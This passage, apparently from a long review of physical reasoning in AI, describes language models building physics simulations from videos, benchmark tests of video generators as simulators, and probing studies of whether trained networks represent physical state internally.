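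Every pair of masses with the right ratio gives the same answer to questions about those two balls, but the actual masses matter when a question involves something else, such as whether the ball would break a window. General knowledge from outside the simulation can then help narrow down what the video leaves open. When Cherian and colleagues filmed a robot pushing a tray of real boxes that weighed about 18 grams each, CMA-ES estimated the mass at 0.76 grams and another standard method estimated 49 grams. The language model o1 estimated 12 grams, perhaps by drawing on general knowledge of what small boxes weigh, though the test covered only one kind of box.

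### Formulas instead of time steps

Most later tests use *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019), the set of questions about videos of colliding objects. The 20,000 five-second videos show cubes, spheres and cylinders, all the same size, moving on a flat table. The relevant questions ask what caused an event, what will happen next, or what would have happened without a certain object. Each question has up to four options, any number of which may be correct, and a system scores only if it judges every option correctly.

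Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMind*, built a system that reconstructs each video once, before it sees any question. Its engine has no time steps. Between collisions, an object on the table moves in a straight line and slows at a constant rate, so a formula gives the distance it has travelled:

distance = vτ − ½μgτ²

Here v is the object's speed at the start of the stretch, and τ is the shorter of the time elapsed and the stopping time, v/(μg). An object that starts at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.1 slides 0.51 metres and stops after 1.02 seconds. The program calculates when two objects will next touch, works out their new velocities and starts again from there. It cannot miss a collision between time steps, as an engine with long time steps can, but its formulas cover only free flight and straight-line sliding.

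When Yang and colleagues replaced PhysMind's formulas with fixed time steps, accuracy on a 100-video test fell from 73.1 to 30.8 per cent. Zeng and colleagues, many of whom also worked on PhysMind, later paired one search method with several engines. Accuracy was 53.6 per cent with PhysMind's formulas and 73.8 per cent with MuJoCo, which uses time steps. The earlier drop therefore probably had more to do with how hard it was to fit parameters through a long chain of steps than with the time steps themselves.

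On 1,000 CLEVRER videos, PhysMind answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5.5 answering directly. Its advantage came entirely from counterfactual questions, on which it scored 70.6 per cent to GPT-5.5's 51.3. On predictive questions, GPT-5.5 scored 85.7 per cent to PhysMind's 67.0. Yang and colleagues point out that a prediction can often be made by continuing a motion already visible in the video, whereas removing an object can cause collisions that the video never shows. In the smaller test, PhysMind's counterfactual score fell from 71.9 to 16.2 per cent when it had the tracked motions but could not run altered versions of the scene.

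PhysMind did much worse on Physion++, where the answer depends on a hidden property. In one kind of scene, a ball bounces off a wall, a curtain hides a rearrangement, and the system must predict whether the same ball's next bounce will take it into a target. PhysMind was right in 59.6 per cent of 384 scenes, compared with 58.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and about 50 per cent for guessing. The scenes come in pairs with the same layout but different properties and opposite outcomes, and PhysMind got both right in 27.1 per cent of pairs. Together, these figures mean that it gave the same answer to both scenes in about 65 per cent of pairs, so it usually missed the effect of the hidden property.

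Yang and colleagues also traced all 117 errors in the 100-video test to their earliest visible cause. They attributed 92 per cent to problems in building the simulated world, such as faulty outlines, badly fitted motion or objects that were in view too briefly. This fits Davis and Marcus's claim that setting up a simulation can be harder than running it. But the set-up no longer takes days of human work. Fees for the language model were less than two cents per question, about a sixth of what GPT-5.5 cost.

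### Asking the World, step by step

PhysMind could handle only rigid objects, and the only change it could make to a scene was to remove one of them. In *Asking the World*, Zeng and colleagues gave the language model more choices. Their system uses Gemini-3-Flash, without extra training, and an engine that can combine rigid and soft objects, cloth, ropes and fluids. It works as follows:

1. Choose what to represent. The model watches the video, reads the questions, picks out the relevant objects and assigns each a type of material. It also decides between flat outlines and three-dimensional shapes. Flat outlines are enough if they capture every contact, but not if cloth folds over or one object hides the place where two others touch.
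2. Track the objects. Separate vision networks outline each object, follow it from frame to frame and estimate its shape, including the side facing away from the camera. The model inspects the outlines and can ask for new ones.
3. Fit the physical parameters, so that the simulated motion matches the film. If the match stays poor, the model can change the type of material. In one case, it replaced a rigid object with a soft one after seeing it deform.
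4. Fix the world. The model can no longer change the objects, materials or fitted parameters of this base version.
5. Experiment. To predict, the model lets the simulation run past the end of the video. For a counterfactual question, it makes an altered copy, such as a billiard table without the brown ball, runs it and reads off the list of collisions.

Step 3 uses the cross-entropy method, which searches by repeatedly guessing and keeping the best guesses. Suppose a filmed block starts at 2 metres per second and slides 1 metre before it stops. The friction coefficient must be about 0.20, but a program that can only run simulations has to search for it. It might start with a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and draw six values from it.

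| Friction coefficient tried | Simulated distance (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two best values have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The program moves its bell curve most of the way towards them. If it gives the old curve a weight of 0.2 and the best values a weight of 0.8, the new centre is

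0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.34

and the new standard deviation, worked out in the same way, is 0.08. The next six values will cluster around 0.34, the lowest of them will usually fit best, and after a few more rounds the centre will be close to 0.20. A lower limit on the standard deviation keeps the search from settling too early. In a real scene, the program fits many parameters at once, and it starts with a short stretch of the video before adding later collisions.

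### Results

Zeng and colleagues tested the system on CLEVRER, on 60 videos they filmed themselves, and on ContPhy, a benchmark of softer materials. In *ContPhy*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) used the game engine Unity to simulate liquids trickling past sticks into containers, cloths dragged over hidden objects, loads hanging from ropes and pulleys, and soft balls rolling towards pits. They also built an early system in which a language model turned questions into programs and a particle simulator predicted the motion, but the system needed the scene's three-dimensional points as input.

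The table shows the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly.

| Questions | Asking the World | GPT-5.5, direct | Gemini-3-Flash, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CLEVRER, all** | **80.8** | **67.2** | **34.3** |
| Causes | 83.9 | 77.2 | 50.3 |
| Prediction | 88.6 | 85.7 | 42.7 |
| Counterfactual | 75.2 | 51.3 | 16.6 |
| **ContPhy, all** | **70.6** | **67.0** | **42.5** |
| Physical properties | 81.7 | 75.5 | 60.0 |
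| Prediction | 62.2 | 50.8 | 43.9 |
| Counterfactual | 63.0 | 69.5 | 23.2 |
| Reaching a goal | 67.2 | 69.1 | 22.4 |
| **Real videos, all** | **71.7** | **43.3** | **33.3** |
| Billiards, counterfactual | 85.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| Bouncing balls, prediction | 70.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Toy cars, prediction | 60.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

The comparison with Gemini-3-Flash is the cleanest, since the same model was tested on the same videos with and without the tools, and the gains are very large. The open model Qwen3-VL also improved, from 38.9 to 76.3 per cent on a 100-video sample of CLEVRER and from 45.2 to 62.5 per cent on a similar sample of ContPhy.

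The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less clear. GPT-5.5 saw only eight still frames from each video. In a five-second CLEVRER video, the frames are more than half a second apart, and a collision can easily fall between two of them, so some of its errors may come from events it did not see. Zeng and colleagues also did not try GPT-5.5 as the model that runs the engine, so nobody can tell from these results how much an engine would add to a stronger model.

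GPT-5.5 did better on ContPhy's counterfactual questions even with eight frames and no engine. In CLEVRER, an engine helped most on counterfactual questions, so its advantage seems to depend on how well it can reproduce the materials. Direct answers are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 27.3 per cent on the same CLEVRER questions, 40 points below GPT-5.5. The tests do not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which might narrow the gap further or build better simulations.

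The real videos are important because an engine generated all the others. Bullet produced the motion in CLEVRER, so another engine with the right parameters can match it almost perfectly, which it can't do for real objects. Asking the World answered 43 of the 60 real questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 26, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But 10 of the 17 extra correct answers came from billiards, the scenes most like CLEVRER. On the 20 yes-or-no questions about bouncing balls, Asking the World got 14 right, and Gemini-3-Flash got 12 without an engine.

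Nobody can film what would have happened without a certain ball, so Zeng and colleagues relied on human judgment for the correct answers to the billiards questions. They also kept only the questions that observers could answer with high confidence. The test therefore leaves out close calls, where a slight error in the simulation would matter most.

### Where the improvement comes from

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it on 100 videos from each benchmark.

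| What the language model had | CLEVRER (%) | ContPhy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video and question only | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Also the objects' outlines, tracks and shapes | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| Also one simulation, without revision | 75.4 | 59.1 |
| Full system, with revision and further experiments | 82.3 | 68.0 |

On CLEVRER, running a simulation added 33 points and revising it added 7. Most of the improvement therefore came from the step-by-step calculation, which a better description of the scene could not replace. On ContPhy, which includes cloth and fluids, improving the simulation through revision and further experiments added 9 points, about as much as the 8 points gained from running one in the first place.

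Fitting the parameters was just as important for rigid objects. In a separate run on the CLEVRER sample, the system scored 82.8 per cent with the cross-entropy method, 43.5 per cent with the same number of random guesses, and 26.7 per cent with the engine's default parameters. The typical error in the simulated paths was 0.8 centimetres with the cross-entropy method and 29 centimetres with the defaults. The engine mattered too, since MuJoCo with the same search scored 9 points lower than the researchers' own engine.

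However, the scores differed greatly by question type. With default parameters, the system answered only 1.1 per cent of counterfactual questions correctly but 97.1 per cent of predictive ones, slightly more than with fitted parameters. Such an inaccurate simulation could hardly have produced those predictions, which the system may have got from the tracked motion at the end of the video. Its high predictive score on CLEVRER is therefore weak evidence for simulation, and much weaker than its counterfactual score, even though Davis and Marcus consider prediction the task most suitable for simulation.

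### The objections of 2016

The table compares these results with the difficulties that Davis and Marcus listed.

| Difficulty | What the tests show |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model and an idealization | The language model can choose among five kinds of material and correct some mistakes. No scene involved cutting or tearing. |
| Hidden properties | A search can recover them if they clearly affect the filmed motion. PhysMind mostly failed on Physion++. |
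| Hidden sides of objects | A trained network can fill them in well enough for simple shapes. |
| Tasks other than prediction | Simulation can find causes and test changes. The questions named the changes, so the systems did not have to invent a plan or a design. |
| Starts that magnify small differences | Limited precision accounted for a fifth of PhysMind's errors. |
| Irrelevant surroundings | The scenes were small and contained little that was irrelevant. |
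| Quick inferences | Nobody checked whether a simple rule would have given the same answers. |
| Knowledge from outside physics, and extremes of scale | The benchmarks did not include them. |

The work best answers the objection about set-up, because a language model can now choose a reasonable idealization for a filmed tabletop scene. But Zeng and colleagues wrote the engine themselves, along with the instructions on when flat outlines are enough and a way of comparing each type of material with the film.

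Their system also needs a video of the scene. It finds the friction and the masses by matching the recorded motion, and it detects a wrong material when the simulation doesn't match the video. This check is impossible for the lost suitcase, which nobody filmed, or for a table that a shopper has yet to choose. A language model could still write a simulation for these cases, but it would have to guess the parameters and would have no video to check them against.

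Each benchmark question specifies the objects and what to predict or change, so the systems never have to work out what is worth simulating, as they would with the lizard passage. Language models have probably learned that predators notice shadows, and GPT-5.5 could very likely explain the passage if asked. But it would have that explanation before running a physics engine, so simulating the sunlit lizard would add little.

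## Video generators used as simulators

*Asking the World* needs a video of a scene before it can build a matching simulation. A video generator needs much less. Given a photograph of a bowl at the edge of a shelf and the sentence "the bowl slips off", it produces a few seconds of video in which the bowl falls. The user doesn't have to supply the bowl's mass, its material or the shape of its far side. Researchers hope that such generators can replace physics engines as a source of training data for robots (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, *WorldBench*, 2026).

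### From one picture to a film

Many current generators use diffusion. The network starts with random noise in place of the missing frames and gradually removes it, guided by the first frame and the prompt, until a clear clip remains. Each step removes noise from all the frames together and does not advance the clip in time, so within a single clip, the generator does not run the loop that simulated the falling ball. Autoregressive generators come closer to running that loop because they predict each piece of a clip from the earlier pieces.

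A diffusion generator can make a longer video by adding one clip to the end of another. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) describe a generator called Wan-VACE in *Dreaming in Distribution*. It takes as input the first frame of the video and up to 41 recent frames (about 2.6 seconds), adds 40 new frames, and repeats the process. They found that over several rounds the motion became erratic, and people and backgrounds gradually changed.

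A physics engine avoids this kind of drift because it stores every object's position and speed in an explicit state, even when the object is behind a wall. It also applies laws that a programmer has written down. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that video generators have no explicit state. It adds that when a generated apple falls, the reason may be the dynamics of the scene or just that the prompt mentioned falling. (A network might still keep some record of the scene in its internal activity, which is a separate question.)

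### What the first frame leaves out

A photograph shows a ball's height but not its velocity, so a ball in mid-air could be rising or falling. A physics engine can't simulate the ball's motion from the photograph alone because it needs an initial velocity. A video generator can still produce a video, but the photograph doesn't determine the ball's velocity in it.

Video generators predict physical events better when they are given several frames instead of one. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested two generators with both kinds of input on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of filmed experiments. VideoPoet scored 29.5 out of 100 with several frames and 20.3 with one, while Lumiere scored 23.0 and 19.0.

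The prompt can also leave out essential information. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark's 198 prompts and found 69 unclear. In one experiment, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. The prompt didn't indicate the ball's speed, and in one generated video the ball stopped. The corrected prompt states that the ball hits the duck. This makes the test fairer by implying that the ball is fast enough to reach the duck, but it also gives away part of the outcome.

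A generator fills such gaps with whatever its training videos make likely. This helps with the far side of a bowl, and it partly answers Davis and Marcus's objection that there is no natural probability distribution over shapes. But the video does not show which details came from the photograph and which came from the training data. Even visible details can change. When Motamed and colleagues gave Lumiere a video of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, the more common colour.

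A video generator fills in facts that a photograph leaves out. A user could see how these vary by generating many videos from different random noise and counting the outcomes, as in Monte Carlo simulation. The counts would be useful if the videos varied only in the missing facts, but they also vary in things that are not uncertain. Upadhyay and colleagues found that objects accelerated downwards at different rates in repeated videos of the same object on the same path. The user no longer has to supply complete information, but the answer still depends on the missing facts, and what the generator fills in is mixed with errors in its physics.

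### Realistic, lawful and correct

A video can look real, obey the laws of physics and show what would actually happen in a particular scene. It can have one of these properties without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

| Generated video | Looks real | Obeys physics | Right for this scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lit match touches water, and a candle appears and catches fire | Yes | No | No |
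| A child who has begun to fall runs on without stumbling | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| A dropped ball falls at a third of the proper speed and lands in the right place | Perhaps | No | Yes, unless timing matters |

The match and candle come from a Runway Gen 3 video in Motamed and colleagues' tests. Every frame was high quality, but the sequence was impossible.

Physics-IQ mainly tests whether a generated video matches what happens in a particular scene. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments twice each from three angles. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A generator sees either a single frame or up to the first three seconds of an eight-second video, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. The score depends on how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much things move. A score of 100 means the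 generated video is as close to the real one as a second filming of the same experiment.

A version of VideoPoet scored 29.5, the highest of the eight systems tested in January 2025. It showed paint smearing on glass well, but VideoPoet and Runway Gen 3, the two best models, failed to show a knife cutting a tangerine. This failure is notable because learning from video should help most where programmers lack a theory, and cutting is one of Davis and Marcus's main examples of this.

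To measure realism separately, Motamed and colleagues showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of each experiment and asked which was generated. Sora's videos were the hardest to identify, with Gemini right 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. But Sora had the lowest physics score, 10.0. Across all eight systems, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249).

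With only eight systems, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant, so this test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Sora also lost marks for cutting to new camera shots, which violates the instructions but has little to do with physics. WorldBench, by contrast, found that when 50 people rated generated videos of simple scenes, their realism ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with how closely the objects' positions matched the correct ones. Realism can therefore be a useful clue when the scenes are simple and people are judging the motion, but the match and candle show that it doesn't guarantee correct physics.

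### Scores since 2025

Rädsch and colleagues ran newer generators on Physics-IQ. The table lists scores for systems that started from a single frame, under the original prompts and scoring rules.

| Generator | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Published January 2025 | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | Published January 2025 | 22.8 |
| Sora 2 | Tested October 2025 | 42.8 |
| Sora 2 | Tested April 2026 | 12.7 |
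| Grok Imagine | Published June 2026 | 32.9 |
| Wan 2.2 | Published June 2026 | 35.4 |

The best scores have risen considerably but are still far below 100. Sora 2's score fell by 30 points in the six months from October to April, though the product's name stayed the same, so scores for commercial generators need to be dated. The October score comes from a single run, but four runs in April gave nearly identical results. Better prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so a low score on this test may reflect camera movement as much as bad physics.

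The revised benchmark has clearer prompts, ignores movements unrelated to the experiment, and weights every video equally. On this version, the six generators tested in 2026 scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine).

### Measuring gravity in a generated video

WorldBench tests whether a video obeys physics by measuring physical constants in it. Upadhyay and colleagues filmed objects falling, steel balls sinking through liquids and a steel block sliding down ramps. They placed a checkerboard of known size in the background and kept each object at a known distance from the camera, so a program could convert its position in the picture into metres. For a falling object, the program fits the curve

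height = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

and reads off g. On the real films of straight drops it found 9.78 metres per second squared, very close to the true 9.81.

The generators then continued the same kinds of scene from their opening frames. The table shows results for simulated drops, with the standard deviation after each average. The last column applies each average to the half-metre drop used earlier, which takes 0.32 seconds in reality.

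| Generator | Starts from | Measured gravity (m/s²) | Time to fall half a metre (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2.5 | Short video | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 0.31 |
| Kling 3.0 | One frame | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 0.41 |
| Cosmos-2 (smaller version) | Short video | 4.3 ± 5.1 | 0.48 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | One frame | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 0.90 |
| Wan 2.2 | One frame | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.93 |
| CogVideoX | One frame | −0.2 ± 2.4 | Never lands |

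Even Cosmos-2.5, which had a good average overall, varied widely between videos, and it averaged only 4.8 on real scenes. The smaller Cosmos-2 showed the opposite pattern, averaging 8.9 on real scenes. Most videos still showed paths with a realistic shape, either straight down or curved.

Slow motion may explain some of the low figures. If a video shows a correct fall at half speed, the measured gravity is a quarter of the true value, because g is inversely proportional to the square of the fall time. A correct fall slowed down 2.8 times would give Runway's average. Such a video could still show where a ball will land, but it couldn't be used to predict when.

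The aim of WorldBench is to test one physical concept at a time, but gravity also affects its friction test. The program calculates the friction coefficient μ from the acceleration a of a block on a ramp with angle θ:

μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

The friction estimate uses the true value of g. On a 45-degree ramp, a generator with half the proper gravity and the correct friction coefficient for plastic, 0.22, would therefore appear to have a coefficient of 0.61. Several generators had estimated coefficients between 0.44 and 0.61 for plastic, so some of this error may come from incorrect gravity.

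The generators did better at ranking materials than at reproducing their coefficients. Most of them reliably gave rubber more friction than plastic. They did little better than chance with liquids, and the honey in their videos behaved much like thinner fluids.

### Levers and combined laws

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on three textbook ideas: centre of mass, lever balance and inertia. Each generator gets a first frame and a description of the set-up. The lever test is scored only on whether the lever ends in the right position, which follows from the same weight-times-distance rule as for a balance beam.

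None of the seven generators reached 50 per cent on the lever task, the score Mak and colleagues treat as guessing. Pyramid Flow scored 47.6 per cent, Sora 2 40 per cent and Veo 3.1 35 per cent. The percentages suggest that there were only about 20 levers, so the ranking means little. LTX-Video scored 4.8 per cent, which is too low for guessing, perhaps because its levers rarely settled in a recognisable position. GPT-5 scored 66.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions about whether levers would balance. The tasks were not identical, but generating a video is clearly a less direct way to predict balance than multiplying weight by distance on each side.

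One experiment tests inertia by quickly pulling a sheet of paper from under an object. In Sora 2's video, the object stayed roughly where it was, as it should. In LTX-Video's version, the object lifted or accelerated for no reason.

The centre-of-mass results are harder to interpret. Mak and colleagues compared each object's generated position with its real one. LTX-Video's objects were closest to their real positions on average, at 76 pixels away, but overlapped least with the real objects, at 0.5 per cent. The two measures disagree so much that neither is a safe guide to how well a generator handles balance.

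Everyday events usually involve several physical laws in succession. When a ball rolls off a table, its speed at the edge determines how far away it lands. *Apple-π* (2026) tested video models on such combinations and found that the models generally handled them worse than scenes governed by one law. It attributes this to difficulty in carrying position, velocity and contact from one stage to the next. A physics engine does this by storing them in an explicit state.

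### Accidents that do not happen

Peddi and colleagues tested video generators on events that people film by chance. They collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and cooking mistakes, cut each one at the point where the mishap had become unavoidable, and had the generators continue from there. People then compared a large sample of the results with what really happened, and judged realism separately.

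| Generator | Same event, no warning (%) | Same event, with warning (%) | Physically realistic, no warning (%) | Physically realistic, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 | 45.3 | 57.4 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| PixVerse | 8.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 7.7 |

Without a warning, the generators tended to return to routine activity. People who were about to fall carried on with what they were doing.

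A multimodal language model that had seen only the part before the cut wrote the warning, stating that something was about to go wrong and what the consequence would be. With the warning in its prompt, Wan-2.7 showed the right event in 62.2 per cent of the clips that people could decide on (95 per cent confidence interval 46.3 to 77.8). So Wan-2.7 could often depict the accident once the language model had predicted it, but did not produce it unprompted. Realism and correctness need separate scores, because the warning made Wan-VACE's videos correct more often but physically realistic less often.

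This tendency towards routine is a serious fault in a simulator, because people often want a prediction when something might go wrong. If someone generated a hundred videos of the tool balanced on the edge of the scaffold, the tool might stay there in nearly all of them, because tools in ordinary videos stay where they are.

### Drawing the moments in between

A generator may do better if it has to produce the intermediate stages one at a time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Time*, tried this with image generators, which make single pictures instead of videos. The method works as follows:

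1. Show the model five pictures of a scene, taken half a second apart.
2. Ask for a picture of the scene half a second after the last one.
3. Keep the new picture in the conversation and ask for the next half-second.
4. Stop after four new pictures, two seconds ahead.

A video generator that draws each picture from the earlier ones works much like the loop of a physics engine, with pictures in place of numerical states. Suppose a ball will hit a wall after one second and bounce back. To draw the scene two seconds ahead directly, the model has to account for the bounce without drawing it. If it draws the intermediate pictures, it can show the ball reaching the wall and continue from there. The earlier pictures also show how fast the ball is moving, which a single picture cannot.

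Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro to compare predicting a scene in small time steps with predicting it in two one-second steps or jumping directly to the final picture. The scenes included bouncing balls, pendulums, pulleys and liquids. For both models, smaller steps generally made the final position more accurate in seven of the eight kinds of scene analysed. The small-step method also beat a stronger form of direct prediction, in which the model reasoned in words and the researchers selected among several attempts.

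The error grew slowly over the two seconds as small mistakes in one picture carried over into the next. Adding still more steps helped little. Each extra picture is another chance to draw something wrong, unlike a shorter time step in a physics engine. The results were more stable when a vision-language model checked each picture and the bad ones were redrawn.

Chain-of-Time's gain over direct prediction is convincing because it appeared in two models and many kinds of scene. Its overall performance is less impressive. It was about as accurate as LTX-Video, a version of which did badly on the levers, and the main tests only required predictions two seconds ahead.

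### Laws or familiar cases

Optimists expect these weaknesses to shrink as generators grow. As Motamed and colleagues present the argument, a network cannot keep predicting the next frame of a video without some grasp of how things move, so training on enough video will force it to learn this. Language models learned grammar in a similar way, by predicting text. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls video generation a "direct and comprehensive pathway" to world models. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues went further in 2025, arguing from tests of Google's Veo 3 that video models are becoming zero-shot learners, able to do many visual tasks they were not trained to do.

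The rise in Physics-IQ scores since January 2025 supports this view. But in WorldBench's tests of motion, support and hidden objects, the version of Cosmos-2 with 14 billion parameters matched the correct positions slightly less well than the version with 2 billion, though two versions of one model are weak evidence about scaling in general.

Sceptics reply that a network can produce convincing video by reproducing common patterns. They add that a network trained only on recordings has to separate causes from coincidences without intervening in the events, whereas a child who pushes a cup off a table learns what the push caused.

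The best way to test whether a video generator has learned physical laws or only patterns is to control its training data. Bingyi Kang and colleagues did this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* by training generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding objects. The generators predicted accurately within the range of speeds and sizes in the training videos, and more data helped with new combinations of familiar elements. Outside that range they failed, and tended to imitate the nearest training example. Motamed and colleagues cite the study as evidence that generators can learn specific laws from enough data. That is fair within the training range, but a generator that had learned a law of motion would also have predicted accurately at speeds outside it.

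The results for commercial generators fit the same pattern. Upadhyay and colleagues found that the generators handled a ball rolling down a ramp well but had more trouble when a block stood at the bottom, which is probably rarer in training videos. When honey flows like an average liquid or an accident turns back into a routine event, a familiar case also seems to have replaced the actual one.

Whether a video generator has learned physical laws may matter less for commonsense reasoning than for physics research, since everyday questions are mostly about familiar things. A generator trained on thousands of videos of dropped cups can show another cup falling without having learned a law of motion. But it is hard to know which questions are familiar enough. Companies rarely disclose their training videos, so when a commercial generator gets an unusual scene right, outsiders usually cannot tell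 whether its training data included something similar.

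## Whether trained networks simulate internally

GPT-5.5 answered about two thirds of the CLEVRER questions correctly without running a physics engine. It might have simulated the motion internally, one state after another. It might also have applied a learned rule, such as that an object keeps going straight until it hits something, or recalled how similar scenes turned out. Internal simulation would extend the range of problems that simulation is known to handle, while the use of rules would support Davis and Marcus's view that physical reasoning relies mostly on other methods.

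### Three routes to one answer

Suppose a block sticks out over the one below it by a quarter of its width. A program can simulate the block and find that it doesn't move. It can apply the rule that a block stays up if its centre is above its support. Or it can match the picture to thousands of slightly uneven towers that stood. All three methods give the same correct answer, so we need other evidence to tell which one the program used, as we do with people.

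| Evidence | Simulation | Learned rule | Recall of similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variables | Track each object's position and motion | Track what the rule needs, such as the overhang | Track resemblance to familiar scenes |
| Updating | Each state comes from the one before | No intermediate states | No intermediate states |
| Altering a variable | The outcome changes as the laws of motion require | The answer changes if the rule uses that variable | The answer changes if the scene now resembles other cases |
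| Unfamiliar scenes | Works wherever the same laws apply | Works wherever the rule applies | Gets worse as scenes become less familiar |

Transfer to unfamiliar scenes is weak evidence by itself that a network simulates internally, because a good rule transfers too. A rule about closed containers, for example, applies to a suitcase as well as a fish tank.

Failure on unfamiliar scenes does not rule out simulation either. The falling-ball program was a simulation even though it put the ball almost nine centimetres below the floor. A network could also misread a picture and then simulate correctly from that misreading, or compute the right outcome and then give it in the wrong form.

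### Probing video encoders

Researchers look for internal variables with probes. They show a network many scenes in which they know, for example, a ball's speed, and record the network's activity at one layer. They then fit a simple formula that estimates the speed from that activity:

estimate = W · h + b

Here h is the list of activity values, and W and b are numbers chosen to fit the examples. If the formula also works for new scenes, the speed can be read from that layer.

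Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed two kinds of video encoder, which are networks that turn videos into lists of numbers. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own encoding of missing parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels. Some of the test videos showed a single ball moving in a straight line. Others came from IntPhys, a benchmark in which half the videos contain an impossible event, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone.

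The ball's speed was readable from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth in V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes for impossible events rose from near chance to between 85 and 95 per cent. Their accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

V-JEPA 2's layers combine information from different places and moments in the video. The researchers then stopped the layers around this depth from combining information from nearby places and moments. In the table, a direction score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

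| Information the layers could not combine | Direction of motion (score) | Impossible events (% right) | Recognising still images (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Nearby places or moments (shorter range) | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

These layers matter for motion, since recognition of still images barely declined. In the last row, the probe still detected some impossible events even though direction was almost unreadable. In the row above, direction was easy to read, but the probe performed close to chance. The network therefore does not seem to detect impossible events by using a record of which way things are moving. A geometric comparison supports this, because the parts of the network's activity that carry information about direction and about impossible events overlap no more than random parts would.

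Joseph and colleagues conclude that these encoders do not work like a physics engine, which keeps one compact record of motion and uses it for everything. Their evidence for this is good, but it is weaker against simulation in general, because a simulator could store its variables in a distributed form. The encoders also received the whole video, so they could detect that an object had vanished without predicting anything. V-JEPA 2 makes its predictions in a separate component, whose steps the study did not trace.

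The researchers also tried to change the direction the network represented. Changing the activity along a single probe left an average error of more than 80 degrees, not much better than the 90 degrees expected from a random direction. Changing it along dozens of probes at once reduced the error to less than half a degree. But they measured success with a probe, so the result does not show that the network would have predicted a different future.

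The information may be more spread out in some networks than in others. Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 separate directions in the network's activity to account for what it encoded about impossible events. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found that two or three were enough in VideoMAE, although the paper's best probe was only 70.1 per cent accurate.

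### Probing video generators

Generators that produce poor physics may still encode good physics internally. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video generators backwards, from a real video to the noise that would have produced it, and probed their internal activity during this process. For the generator Wan, the probes distinguished possible from impossible videos 81.3 per cent of the time on average across two benchmarks, compared with 71.4 per cent for one version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than guessing, so the networks' processing had made the difference detectable.

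A ball's initial position and velocity were also readable. But the generators had the complete video, including where the ball went, so again they did not have to predict its path.

Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time while Wan generated a video. The videos' plausibility, as measured by the probes, was lowest when the noise was in the early layers, but plausibility was most readable much later, around the 22nd of 30 layers. The layer where a variable is easiest to read may therefore not be the one where the network's output depends on it most.

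*RigidBench* (2026) found that position was easy to read from inside Wan and velocity was not. Removing position information damaged the network's output much more than removing other information, so Wan uses position. The loop that simulated the falling ball also needs velocity, but a generator that processes all frames together could work without it, for instance by comparing positions in different frames.

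### Editing the state

An intervention is most informative when researchers know exactly what the altered scene should look like. To meet this condition, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona trained networks of the same design on two small artificial worlds (*When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, 2026). In one, the network saw sequences of moves in the board game Othello and predicted which moves were legal next. In the other, called Rayworld, two discs moved across a flat space at constant speed. The network saw only a one-dimensional strip of 128 pixels, as if looking at the discs edge-on, and predicted the next strip.

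The researchers changed the colour of a piece, or moved a disc, in the network's internal activity. They then compared the network's next prediction with what a real simulator produced after the same change. A score of +1 means the prediction matched the altered world, and −1 means it matched the original one.

| | Othello | Rayworld |
|---|---|---|
| How well a simple probe reads the state (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
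| Score after editing along the probe | +0.82 | −0.10 |
| Score after overwriting a whole layer | +0.81 | +0.59 |

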